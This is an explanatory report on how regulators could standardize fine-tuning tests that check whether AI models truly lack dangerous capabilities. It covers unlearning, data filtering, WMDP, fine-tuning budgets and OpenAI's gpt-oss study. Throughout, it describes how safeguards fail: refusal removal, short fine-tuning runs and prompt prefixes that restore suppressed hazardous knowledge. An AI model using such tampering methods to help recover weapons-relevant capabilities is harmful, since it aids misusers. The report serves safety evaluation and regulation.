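# Standardizing capability-recovery tests for AI regulation

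## What a capability-recovery test measures

A capability-recovery test checks a developer's claim that an AI model lacks some dangerous capability, such as expert knowledge that would help a person make a biological weapon. The tester fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, under set conditions and measures how much of the capability returns and how much training that took. Most evaluations only question the model, which costs less, but a model can fail every question on a subject while its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, still encode knowledge of it.

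A capability is *suppressed* if the model does not show it but a little training brings it back. It is *absent* if the model never learned it or has truly lost it, and so must learn it as if new. For regulators, the difference matters most with open-weight models, because anyone can download one and recover a suppressed capability with a short fine-tuning run. It also matters with closed models, because their weights can leak, some developers let customers fine-tune them, and a suppressed capability may surface under a prompt that nobody has tried yet.

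### Fine-tuning and its units

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A training program measures the prediction's error, called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers first do this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen body of text. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the program adjusts the weights once. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. An epoch is one pass through the whole body of text.

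Full-parameter fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, which needs much less computation. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing safeguards, lists LoRA among the methods that have made safeguards easier to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on batches of 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each, or at most 32,768 tokens per step. Two epochs covered 305 million tokens in somewhat over 9,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. Pretraining the same models had taken 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many.

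### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

Developers have three main ways to make a capability disappear from view, and they act at different points in a model's life.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals. This training does not target the knowledge behind the answers, and it can be easy to bypass. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) took two hazardous questions that a 34-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer and used an automated search for adversarial prompts to get the answers in under 50 rounds.

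Unlearning also comes after pretraining, but it aims to remove the knowledge itself. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model *f*ᵤ to give every answer with the same probability as a reference model *f*ref retrained from scratch without the unwanted data: p(*f*ᵤ(x) = y) = p(*f*ref(x) = y) for every example (x, y) in the original training data. Approximate unlearning requires only that these probabilities be close. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to do on request, so unlearning for language models is approximate in practice.

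The method that Li and colleagues built, which later papers call RMU, is an example of this approximation. It minimises the loss L = L_forget + α·L_retain. The forget term pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a direction that corresponds to being a novice in the subject. The retain term holds the activations on ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The forget term requires only that hazardous text no longer lead to the activations from which the model previously answered, so the knowledge may remain in the model.

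The earliest method is filtering, in which the developer removes the hazardous data, meaning the training material that teaches the capability, before pretraining begins. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 6.9-billion-parameter models with a list of technical keywords. In a milder variant, a small classifier also reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and every version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the computation.

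In principle, refusal training and unlearning risk leaving a capability suppressed but still present, while filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning it at all. Whether this holds for a particular model has to be tested, because filters miss documents and an unlearning method might conceivably remove the capability.

### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. The benchmark comes from the same paper by Li and colleagues and consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so blind guessing earns 25%. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a public version with 3,668. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 of those in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.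 Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Specialists wrote them about precursors to that knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. The paper reports one check of the proxy, using 122 biology questions that the writers had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

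A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge a malicious user would need. A high score proves much less, because the model may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that multiple-choice questions reward memorised facts and miss hazards that only appear in longer tasks.

Some of the biology questions can also be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, and that three language models shown only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. They therefore removed the questions that those models could guess, leaving 868. Their unfiltered model scored 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the rest. A tester who uses the full set could mistake a model that has learned to guess from the options for one that has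 regained biology knowledge.

### Why a low score settles nothing

Li and colleagues used RMU to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its general knowledge barely changed. To check for remaining knowledge, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, which did little better than chance. They also ran the adversarial prompt search on a larger unlearned model for 2,500 rounds and got gibberish. Neither check showed that the knowledge remained, but when they fine-tuned another unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered.

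Prompts can sometimes recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues took a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. Unlearning had lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.57, and a prefix telling the model to play an absolutely obedient agent raised it to 0.78. But if a prompt search finds nothing, the tester still doesn't know whether the knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

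The clearest demonstration compares a suppressed capability with an absent one. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against a copy of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations hazardous text produces. The circuit-broken model did slightly worse than the filtered ones on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so a regulator reading only those scores would have judged that it had less hazardous knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the circuit-broken model's safeguard quickly failed. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning.

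### The recovery curve

A recovery curve plots a model's score on the dangerous capability against the amount of fine-tuning. In a hypothetical example, three models each score 27% on a four-choice test, while versions of the same models trained on unfiltered data score 65%.

The first model reaches 52% after 10 training steps and 62% after 50, then levels off. The text in 50 steps could hardly have taught it the subject, which suggests that the capability was already present but suppressed. The second model scores 28% after 50 steps, 35% after 500 and 50% after 5,000, a gradual rise much like that of a model learning the subject for the first time. The third still scores 27% after 5,000 steps.

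Real curves resemble the first two. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned several models on an equal mixture of unwanted and ordinary text and counted the steps until each predicted the unwanted text as well as an unfiltered model does. The RMU model needed at most 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of the unwanted text. A model with weakly filtered data needed 325 steps, and one with strictly filtered data needed 350, or 92 million tokens. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that unlearned capabilities return quickly because unlearning concentrates its changes in the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and further training reverses those changes first.

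However, no fixed number of steps separates the two shapes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on data with individual hazardous tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the largest RMU model, while a model filtered by whole documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The gap widened as models grew.

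Recovery speed also depends on how difficult the material is. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, suppressed some of its rules by fine-tuning, and timed their recovery against a network learning from random weights. At three levels of the grammar, the fine-tuned network recovered the suppressed rules much faster than the fresh network learned them, until very long fine-tuning eliminated the advantage. At the bottom level, the fresh network learned the easy rules within a few steps, and the fine-tuned network took longer because it had to undo the suppression. Recovery speed is therefore informative only when compared with the learning speed of a reference model, which is as similar as possible to the tested model but never saw the hazardous data.

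A flat curve is the hardest to interpret because it can have causes other than the absence of the capability. Unlearning may have damaged the model more broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) put 11 versions of one 8-billion-parameter model through the same modest relearning run. An RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while some others regained little because unlearning had damaged their general behaviour. The training may also have been too weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that learning rates below one in a million never restored the knowledge within 510 steps. Finally, the training text may have been unsuitable. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors recovered nothing from text on the same topic, but recovered the facts in a few updates from text with similar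 sentence structure.

### The case for testing by modification

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for fine-tuning as a regulatory test. The argument starts from engineering practice, where a building must bear loads well beyond those it will meet in use. Prompting a model can only establish a lower bound on how dangerous it is. Fine-tuning is a harsher test because it changes the model itself, and it may expose capabilities that prompts missed.

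The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions during each. They added one version that other researchers had published, making 65 models, and ran 11 attacks on each. Five attacks used prompts, four of them found by automated search and one written by hand. The other six modified the model. Two perturbed its activations, each at a different place, and one deleted its least important weights. The remaining three fine-tuned it, using LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, or all weights on biology papers.

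The table shows the version from each method with the highest unlearning score. This score is the drop in WMDP biology accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the drop in accuracy that would take the original model down to guessing. A score of 1 means complete unlearning with no loss of general ability. Representation rerouting, another name for circuit breaking, reduced accuracy from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. The last column measures conversational quality, on which the original model scores 0.78.

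| Method | How it works | WMDP biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best modification | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | raises the loss on hazardous text only | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | displaces activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | RMU, trained under perturbed activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | turns those activations towards noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
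| ELM | trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | sends those activations in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | projects activations to harm hazardous answers | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The best prompt attack gained only one or two points against five of the eight methods. Modifying the model gained more than 30 points against every method except TAR, and TAR's resistance means little because the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

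The fine-tuning was very short. The paper reports using at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although its list of settings includes some runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples. In the shortest and most telling trial, a single step on 64 extracts from *non-hazardous* biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One weight update on harmless text cannot have taught a model expert virology. The update took one forward and one backward pass through the model, while the automated prompt searches took between 630 and 25,600 forward passes.

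Che and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning can help predict the effect of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning runs raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. In a stricter trial, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own prompt attack, which most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of 65 models. The fine-tuned score is therefore a conservative estimate of what a new prompt attack could recover. It is usually high enough, but it is not a guaranteed ceiling, because the institute's attack did better on five models. The estimate also carries over poorly from one subject test to another. When the institute used its own biology evaluation in place of WMDP, the results of most modifications predicted little.

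The study used only one base model, but its main finding has held up in other work. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested a range of unlearning methods and found that some delayed relearning at small learning rates, but none prevented it once the search covered enough learning rates.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a partial exception. After relearning from 60 hazardous examples, a 7-billion-parameter model with a standard unlearning method answered 63% of the biology questions, while one that also had the new defence answered 36%. That is a real difference, but 60 examples is very few, and the result does not show what would happen with 6,000.

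Filtering is the larger exception. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous-topic papers, more than ten times as many as methods applied after training withstood. But the same models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A recovery test measures the knowledge held in a model's weights, so it doesn't measure how well the model can use information supplied in a prompt.

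## Deciding which claim the test must settle

A developer might say that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that recovering the capability would take a lot of resources, or that releasing the model would change little because similar models are already available. A regulator has to choose which of these claims to test before designing the test, because a model can meet one and fail another.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | What the tester compares the model with |
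|---|---|---|
| Absence | The model never learned the capability or has truly lost it | A reference model after the same fine-tuning |
| Cost | Recovering the capability takes at least a stated amount of training | The stated amount |
| Added risk | Releasing the model adds little to what people can already obtain | Other available models |

Suppose a developer filters out every document on one narrow laboratory technique. In the test, the model learns the technique no faster than a reference model does, so the absence claim holds. But the literature on the technique is only 5 million tokens, or about 150 training steps at the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, and one pass through it is enough to teach the model. If the regulator requires recovery to take at least 1,000 steps, both models fail, even though the reference model was never trained on any text about the subject.

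Real figures come close to this. The strictly filtered model in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed only 350 steps. The cost claim will probably also become harder to meet, since more capable models tend to learn a new subject from less text.

The added-risk claim is independent of both. A model that openly displays a dangerous capability can pass if people can already download equally capable models.

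Filtering the training data does not by itself establish the absence claim. The AI company Scale describes joint research on Evo 2, an open-weight biology model whose developers excluded data on dangerous pathogens from its training. The researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it.

Which claim to test depends on the decision the regulator has to make. To check a developer's statement that filtering or unlearning worked, the regulator needs to test the absence claim. For an open-weight release, the cost claim is more useful, because a malicious user doesn't care whether fine-tuning restores knowledge the model already had or teaches it from scratch. The added-risk claim helps the regulator decide whether blocking a particular release would protect anyone.

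### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The best-documented test of the added-risk claim comes from OpenAI. On 5 August 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers, along with a smaller version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first fine-tuned a near-final copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous domains, biology and cybersecurity, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning.

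OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, also covers a third domain, AI self-improvement. The team left that domain out because the model was far from the level of concern and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The researchers imagined an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. The budget is an assumption about the adversary, not a measured cost of recovery. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the study left cost estimates for later work, so it could not have settled a cost claim.

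The team first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's general ability. The team then trained separate versions for the two domains by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes.

The biology version had a web browser during training. Its training material combined public and internal biology datasets with laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model. Because the public material included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, those questions could not also be used to measure the result fairly.

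The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. It worked in a computer terminal and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions. The researchers kept professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final score.

They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could get by evading its safeguards. They also had scores from human experts. The table combines the biology results from the paper and the model card.

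| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
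| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The one-point lead over o3 is very small. The model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss, puts o3 first on that test as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

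The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either, because the model ignored it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up too early, which are weaknesses in general ability.

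OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either domain. OpenAI also found that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it published the weights.

### What the comparison models decided

OpenAI used o3 as a stand-in for its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already placed o3 below that threshold, so a fine-tuned model weaker than o3 should also be below it.

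That inference depends on the judgement about o3. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was the test of errors in published protocols, so that test seemed especially important to the judgement. OpenAI responded by training on more material of this kind and adding the test with unpublished protocols.

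METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it decided through a holistic process. It later said that it had internal thresholds registered in advance, but it did not share them. Another laboratory could try to reproduce the scores, but it would have no published rule for deciding whether they meet the "High" level.

The comparison with open models was even more fragile. According to OpenAI, the team at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. Other developers then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that, given their capabilities, gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier significantly. If OpenAI had closed its list a few weeks earlier, the same gpt-oss scores would have made a weaker case for release.

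A regulator testing the added-risk claim should therefore fix the list of comparison models and its closing date before the developer has any results.

The comparison was also uneven because the team fine-tuned gpt-oss but did not fine-tune the three open models or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the worst those models could do. The error makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, so it does not undermine a pass. But if gpt-oss had come out far ahead, the test could not have shown how much of the gap came from the extra training rather than the model. A fair test would fine-tune every comparison model under the same budget, which the team said it lacked the capacity to do.

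The added-risk claim sets no fixed limit on total risk. Each developer can show that its model is only slightly more capable than the last open release, and after ten such releases the public could have a model that no regulator would have approved in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. An added-risk test can therefore support a regulator's decision but should not be the only test.

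The study did not settle the absence claim either. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology text from the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the team took its closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, and gave it the same training to stop it from refusing requests. The two models did about equally well in biology, as they did on general tests.

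This could mean that an adversary would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, or that the reduction had removed little of what the tests measure. Comparison with a reference model might have shown which explanation was right, but o4-mini is a different model and had seen more biology. The researchers did not fine-tune on the filtered documents, which they list as a way an adversary might get further than they did.

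The outside review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether the release was wise. Three outside reviewers made a total of 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the criteria for "High".

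### Why reinforcement learning needs its own budget

A budget for training on text can be set in tokens or steps. The model learns something from every token, so the number of tokens roughly measures how much the model was taught.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the training program changes the weights to make the successful ones more likely. An attempt can contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, commands and results, but it receives only one score.

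If the model makes 16 attempts at each of the 264 cybersecurity challenges and writes 30,000 tokens per attempt, one round produces about 127 million tokens but only 4,224 scores. Training on the same number of text tokens would give the model about 127 million predictions to learn from. Unlike text training, the round also requires the model to write all of those tokens itself while other computers run the terminals and browsers.

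A limit on steps would therefore control very little. Two laboratories could both train for 500 steps while one used ten times as much computation, simply by allowing longer attempts or more of them. A budget for reinforcement learning has to fix at least:

- the set of tasks and the number of attempts at each;
- the maximum length of an attempt, and how much the model may reason;
- the tools it may use, and the websites it may not visit;
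- the total computation, including what the model spends on writing its attempts.

The final score also needs a limit on the number of tries. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 tries, the success rate on professional challenges would reach 75%. Someone searching public code for weaknesses may be able to make that many tries, but an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably wouldn't risk it. The limit should therefore depend on the kind of misuse the standard is meant to address.

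Unlike training on text, reinforcement learning can also fail because no attempt succeeds, which leaves nothing to reward and teaches the model almost nothing. Every model scored zero without hints in OpenAI's simulated networks, so training directly on those networks would have had no successes to reward. A flat recovery curve in such a test may mean only that the tasks were too hard. The tester should include easier tasks and report how often the model succeeded on them before training.

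Training on text and reinforcement learning also suit different claims. Text can supply facts that a model lacks, while reinforcement learning mostly improves how well it uses what it knows or can look up. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in their biology version to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. Those gains matter for added risk, because a real user has a browser too. They are weak evidence about whether a capability is absent, which depends only on what the weights hold. A test of absence should therefore use text and switch the tools off, while a test of added risk should allow the tools that a capable user would have.

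Testing the cost claim requires both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because the claim concerns the cheapest route to the capability, whichever that is. OpenAI assumed that its hypothetical adversary had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but such tools are becoming easier to obtain. When Meta published the weights of its Muse Spark Open model in October 2026, public software for both methods supported it from the first day, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). A regulator can no longer assume that only a leading laboratory could train such a model with these methods.

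### Open-weight releases in 2026

At least one developer repeated part of OpenAI's test in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release and found no capability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open models.

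The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but its account covers only half of what OpenAI did. It describes training the model not to refuse, but no training in biology or cybersecurity. Testing a model that has stopped refusing shows what it can already do, which is less than what someone could train it to do. The account also gives no budget or scores, so another laboratory could not repeat the test or check how close the result was.

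Thinking Machines recognises the weakness of the added-risk claim. It writes that finding that the models do not advance the frontier is important but not sufficient, and it also considered whether they would make harmful capabilities easier to use. It has not yet said what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, but it promises a more detailed framework.

Meanwhile, the set of models that a new release must be compared with has changed almost completely. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, which beat Muse Spark Open on all seven coding benchmarks in its announcement.

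Amazon's figures also show how much the choice of benchmark matters. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9. If OpenAI proposed to publish GPT-6 Astra's weights, a regulator using DeepSWE might conclude that the release added nothing to what people could already download, while one using Terminal-Bench Science might conclude that it added a great deal. Neither benchmark measures dangerous capabilities, but the same problem can arise with those that do, so a regulator has to name the benchmarks as well as the comparison models.

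### What the law asks as of December 2026

The think tank CFG writes that developers alone judge whether to release open-weight models, with no shared standards to guide them. New laws require more of developers, but they mostly govern processes and documents and do not specify how to design a fine-tuning test.

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest place for such a test. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Neither article mentions fine-tuning or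 specifies a budget, data or a pass mark, but a capability-recovery test could become one of the standardised protocols Article 55 requires.

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter names fine-tuning as one way to elicit a model's capabilities, and calls for signatories to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. This comes close to the cost claim, because it ties the test to what an adversary could do. But the code does not specify how much such an adversary could spend or what training data to use, and it leaves developers to define the levels of risk they will accept.

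American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law mentions fine-tuning when it defines how much computation makes a model a "frontier model", but does not require developers to fine-tune models as a test. It specifies no budget or data for such a test, and developers set their own thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write and publish.

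Outside auditors will soon examine some of this work. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and leading developers have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Auditors can establish whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. But if one framework allows 50 steps of fine-tuning and another 10,000, two honest auditors could approve models that differ greatly in risk. Their verdicts on different developers would be comparable only if they used a common test.

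The US federal government has concentrated on cybersecurity. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The order also required a classified benchmarking process to assess advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Classifying the benchmarks makes it harder for developers to train for them, but it also prevents outside laboratories from checking the results.

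The government can also act after a release, but only while the developer still controls the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. A developer cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded, so for an open-weight model the test has to come before the release.

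The most direct official support for fine-tuning tests is British guidance that has no legal force. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. It also names audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risk. The guidance does not specify a budget, training data or pass mark for the evaluation.

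## Setting the fine-tuning budget

The recovery budget is the most training that the tester may give the tested model. If it is too small, a suppressed capability may not return. If it is very large, the tester can teach the capability to any model, so no model could pass. A regulator has to choose a unit for measuring training before it sets a limit, because laboratories that use different units can follow the same rule and run very different tests.

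### Steps, examples and tokens

Most papers give the length of a fine-tuning run in steps, but the amount of text in a step varies. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 32,768 tokens per step, while Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used 262,144 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Under a limit of 1,000 steps, the first team could train on up to 33 million tokens and the second on 262 million.

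Older studies differ much more. O'Brien and colleagues collected the settings of ten earlier attempts to restore biological knowledge in language models with at least a billion parameters, led by Hu, Sheshadri, Fan, Che, Łucki, Qian, Deeb, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi. The last column below multiplies each study's largest batch by its largest number of steps. This gives an upper limit on the number of examples processed, counting repeats, because a study may not have used its largest batch in its longest run.

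| Study | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Muhamed | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
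| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Łucki's team ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa's but processed at most 3,000 examples, while Tamirisa's processed up to 64,000. The last column grows 5,000-fold from top to bottom. A developer who reports that a model withstood "a published fine-tuning attack" could mean any row of this table. The figures also describe how long the researchers trained, which in some cases was much longer than recovery required, so they can't be used to estimate how much training recovery needs.

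Counting examples fixes the problem of batch size, but an example can be one sentence or several pages long. The table gives no lengths, so readers can't convert its example counts to tokens.

Measuring the budget in tokens avoids both problems, provided the rule settles three details. The first is whether repeated text counts each time. O'Brien and colleagues reached 305 million tokens by going twice through about 150 million. The second is whether ordinary text counts. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports 92 million tokens for its strictly filtered model, but that figure covers only the unwanted half of the text, so the model was trained on about twice as many. The third is which tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to use for counting, because different models cut the same page into different numbers of tokens.

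A limit on tokens still does not account for the size of the model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a page of text takes about ten times as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same page.

### Computation, money and expert time

Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a processor carries out. For fine-tuning that changes all the weights, a standard approximation is

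C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to change the weights. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those N should count only the weights in use. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

To convert computation to money, the tester needs to know a processor's actual speed and rental price. Maiwald and colleagues assume an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, with a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second. Training never reaches the peak, so they assume 34% of it, or about 336 × 10¹² operations per second. They also assume a rental price of $4 an hour. One exaFLOP then takes about 50 minutes and costs $3.30.

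Their longest fine-tuning runs work out as follows:

- 5,000 steps × 262,144 tokens ≈ 1.31 billion tokens
- 6 × 3 billion parameters × 1.31 billion tokens ≈ 24 exaFLOPs
- 24 exaFLOPs ÷ 336 × 10¹² operations per second ≈ 71,000 seconds, or 20 hours
- 20 hours × $4 ≈ $79

The paper's own formula adds a term for the attention layers, which relate each token to the others, and also gives 24 exaFLOPs.

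The dollar figure is the least stable of these. Meta's engineers measured 38% to 43% of peak speed when training their own models, and at 43% the same run would cost about $62. Rental prices also differ between providers and change from month to month. Two laboratories with the same dollar limit could therefore do different amounts of training, which a limit in FLOP would prevent. The rule should set the budget in FLOP, though a dollar figure is useful for explaining it to people who have to judge it.

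Expert time is even harder to standardise. Maiwald and colleagues note that some would-be misusers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all, and a team's experience affects how well its runs go. But no laboratory can show that its 40 hours of expert work are equivalent to another's. A test report can state the hours for information, while the standard reduces their influence by fixing the method in advance.

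### What recovery cost in the UK protein study

Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes the UK AI Security Institute, have made the most careful measurement so far of the resources needed to recover a capability. They studied protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as an ordinary language model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers usually publish the weights, and someone could misuse the models to help design a dangerous pathogen.

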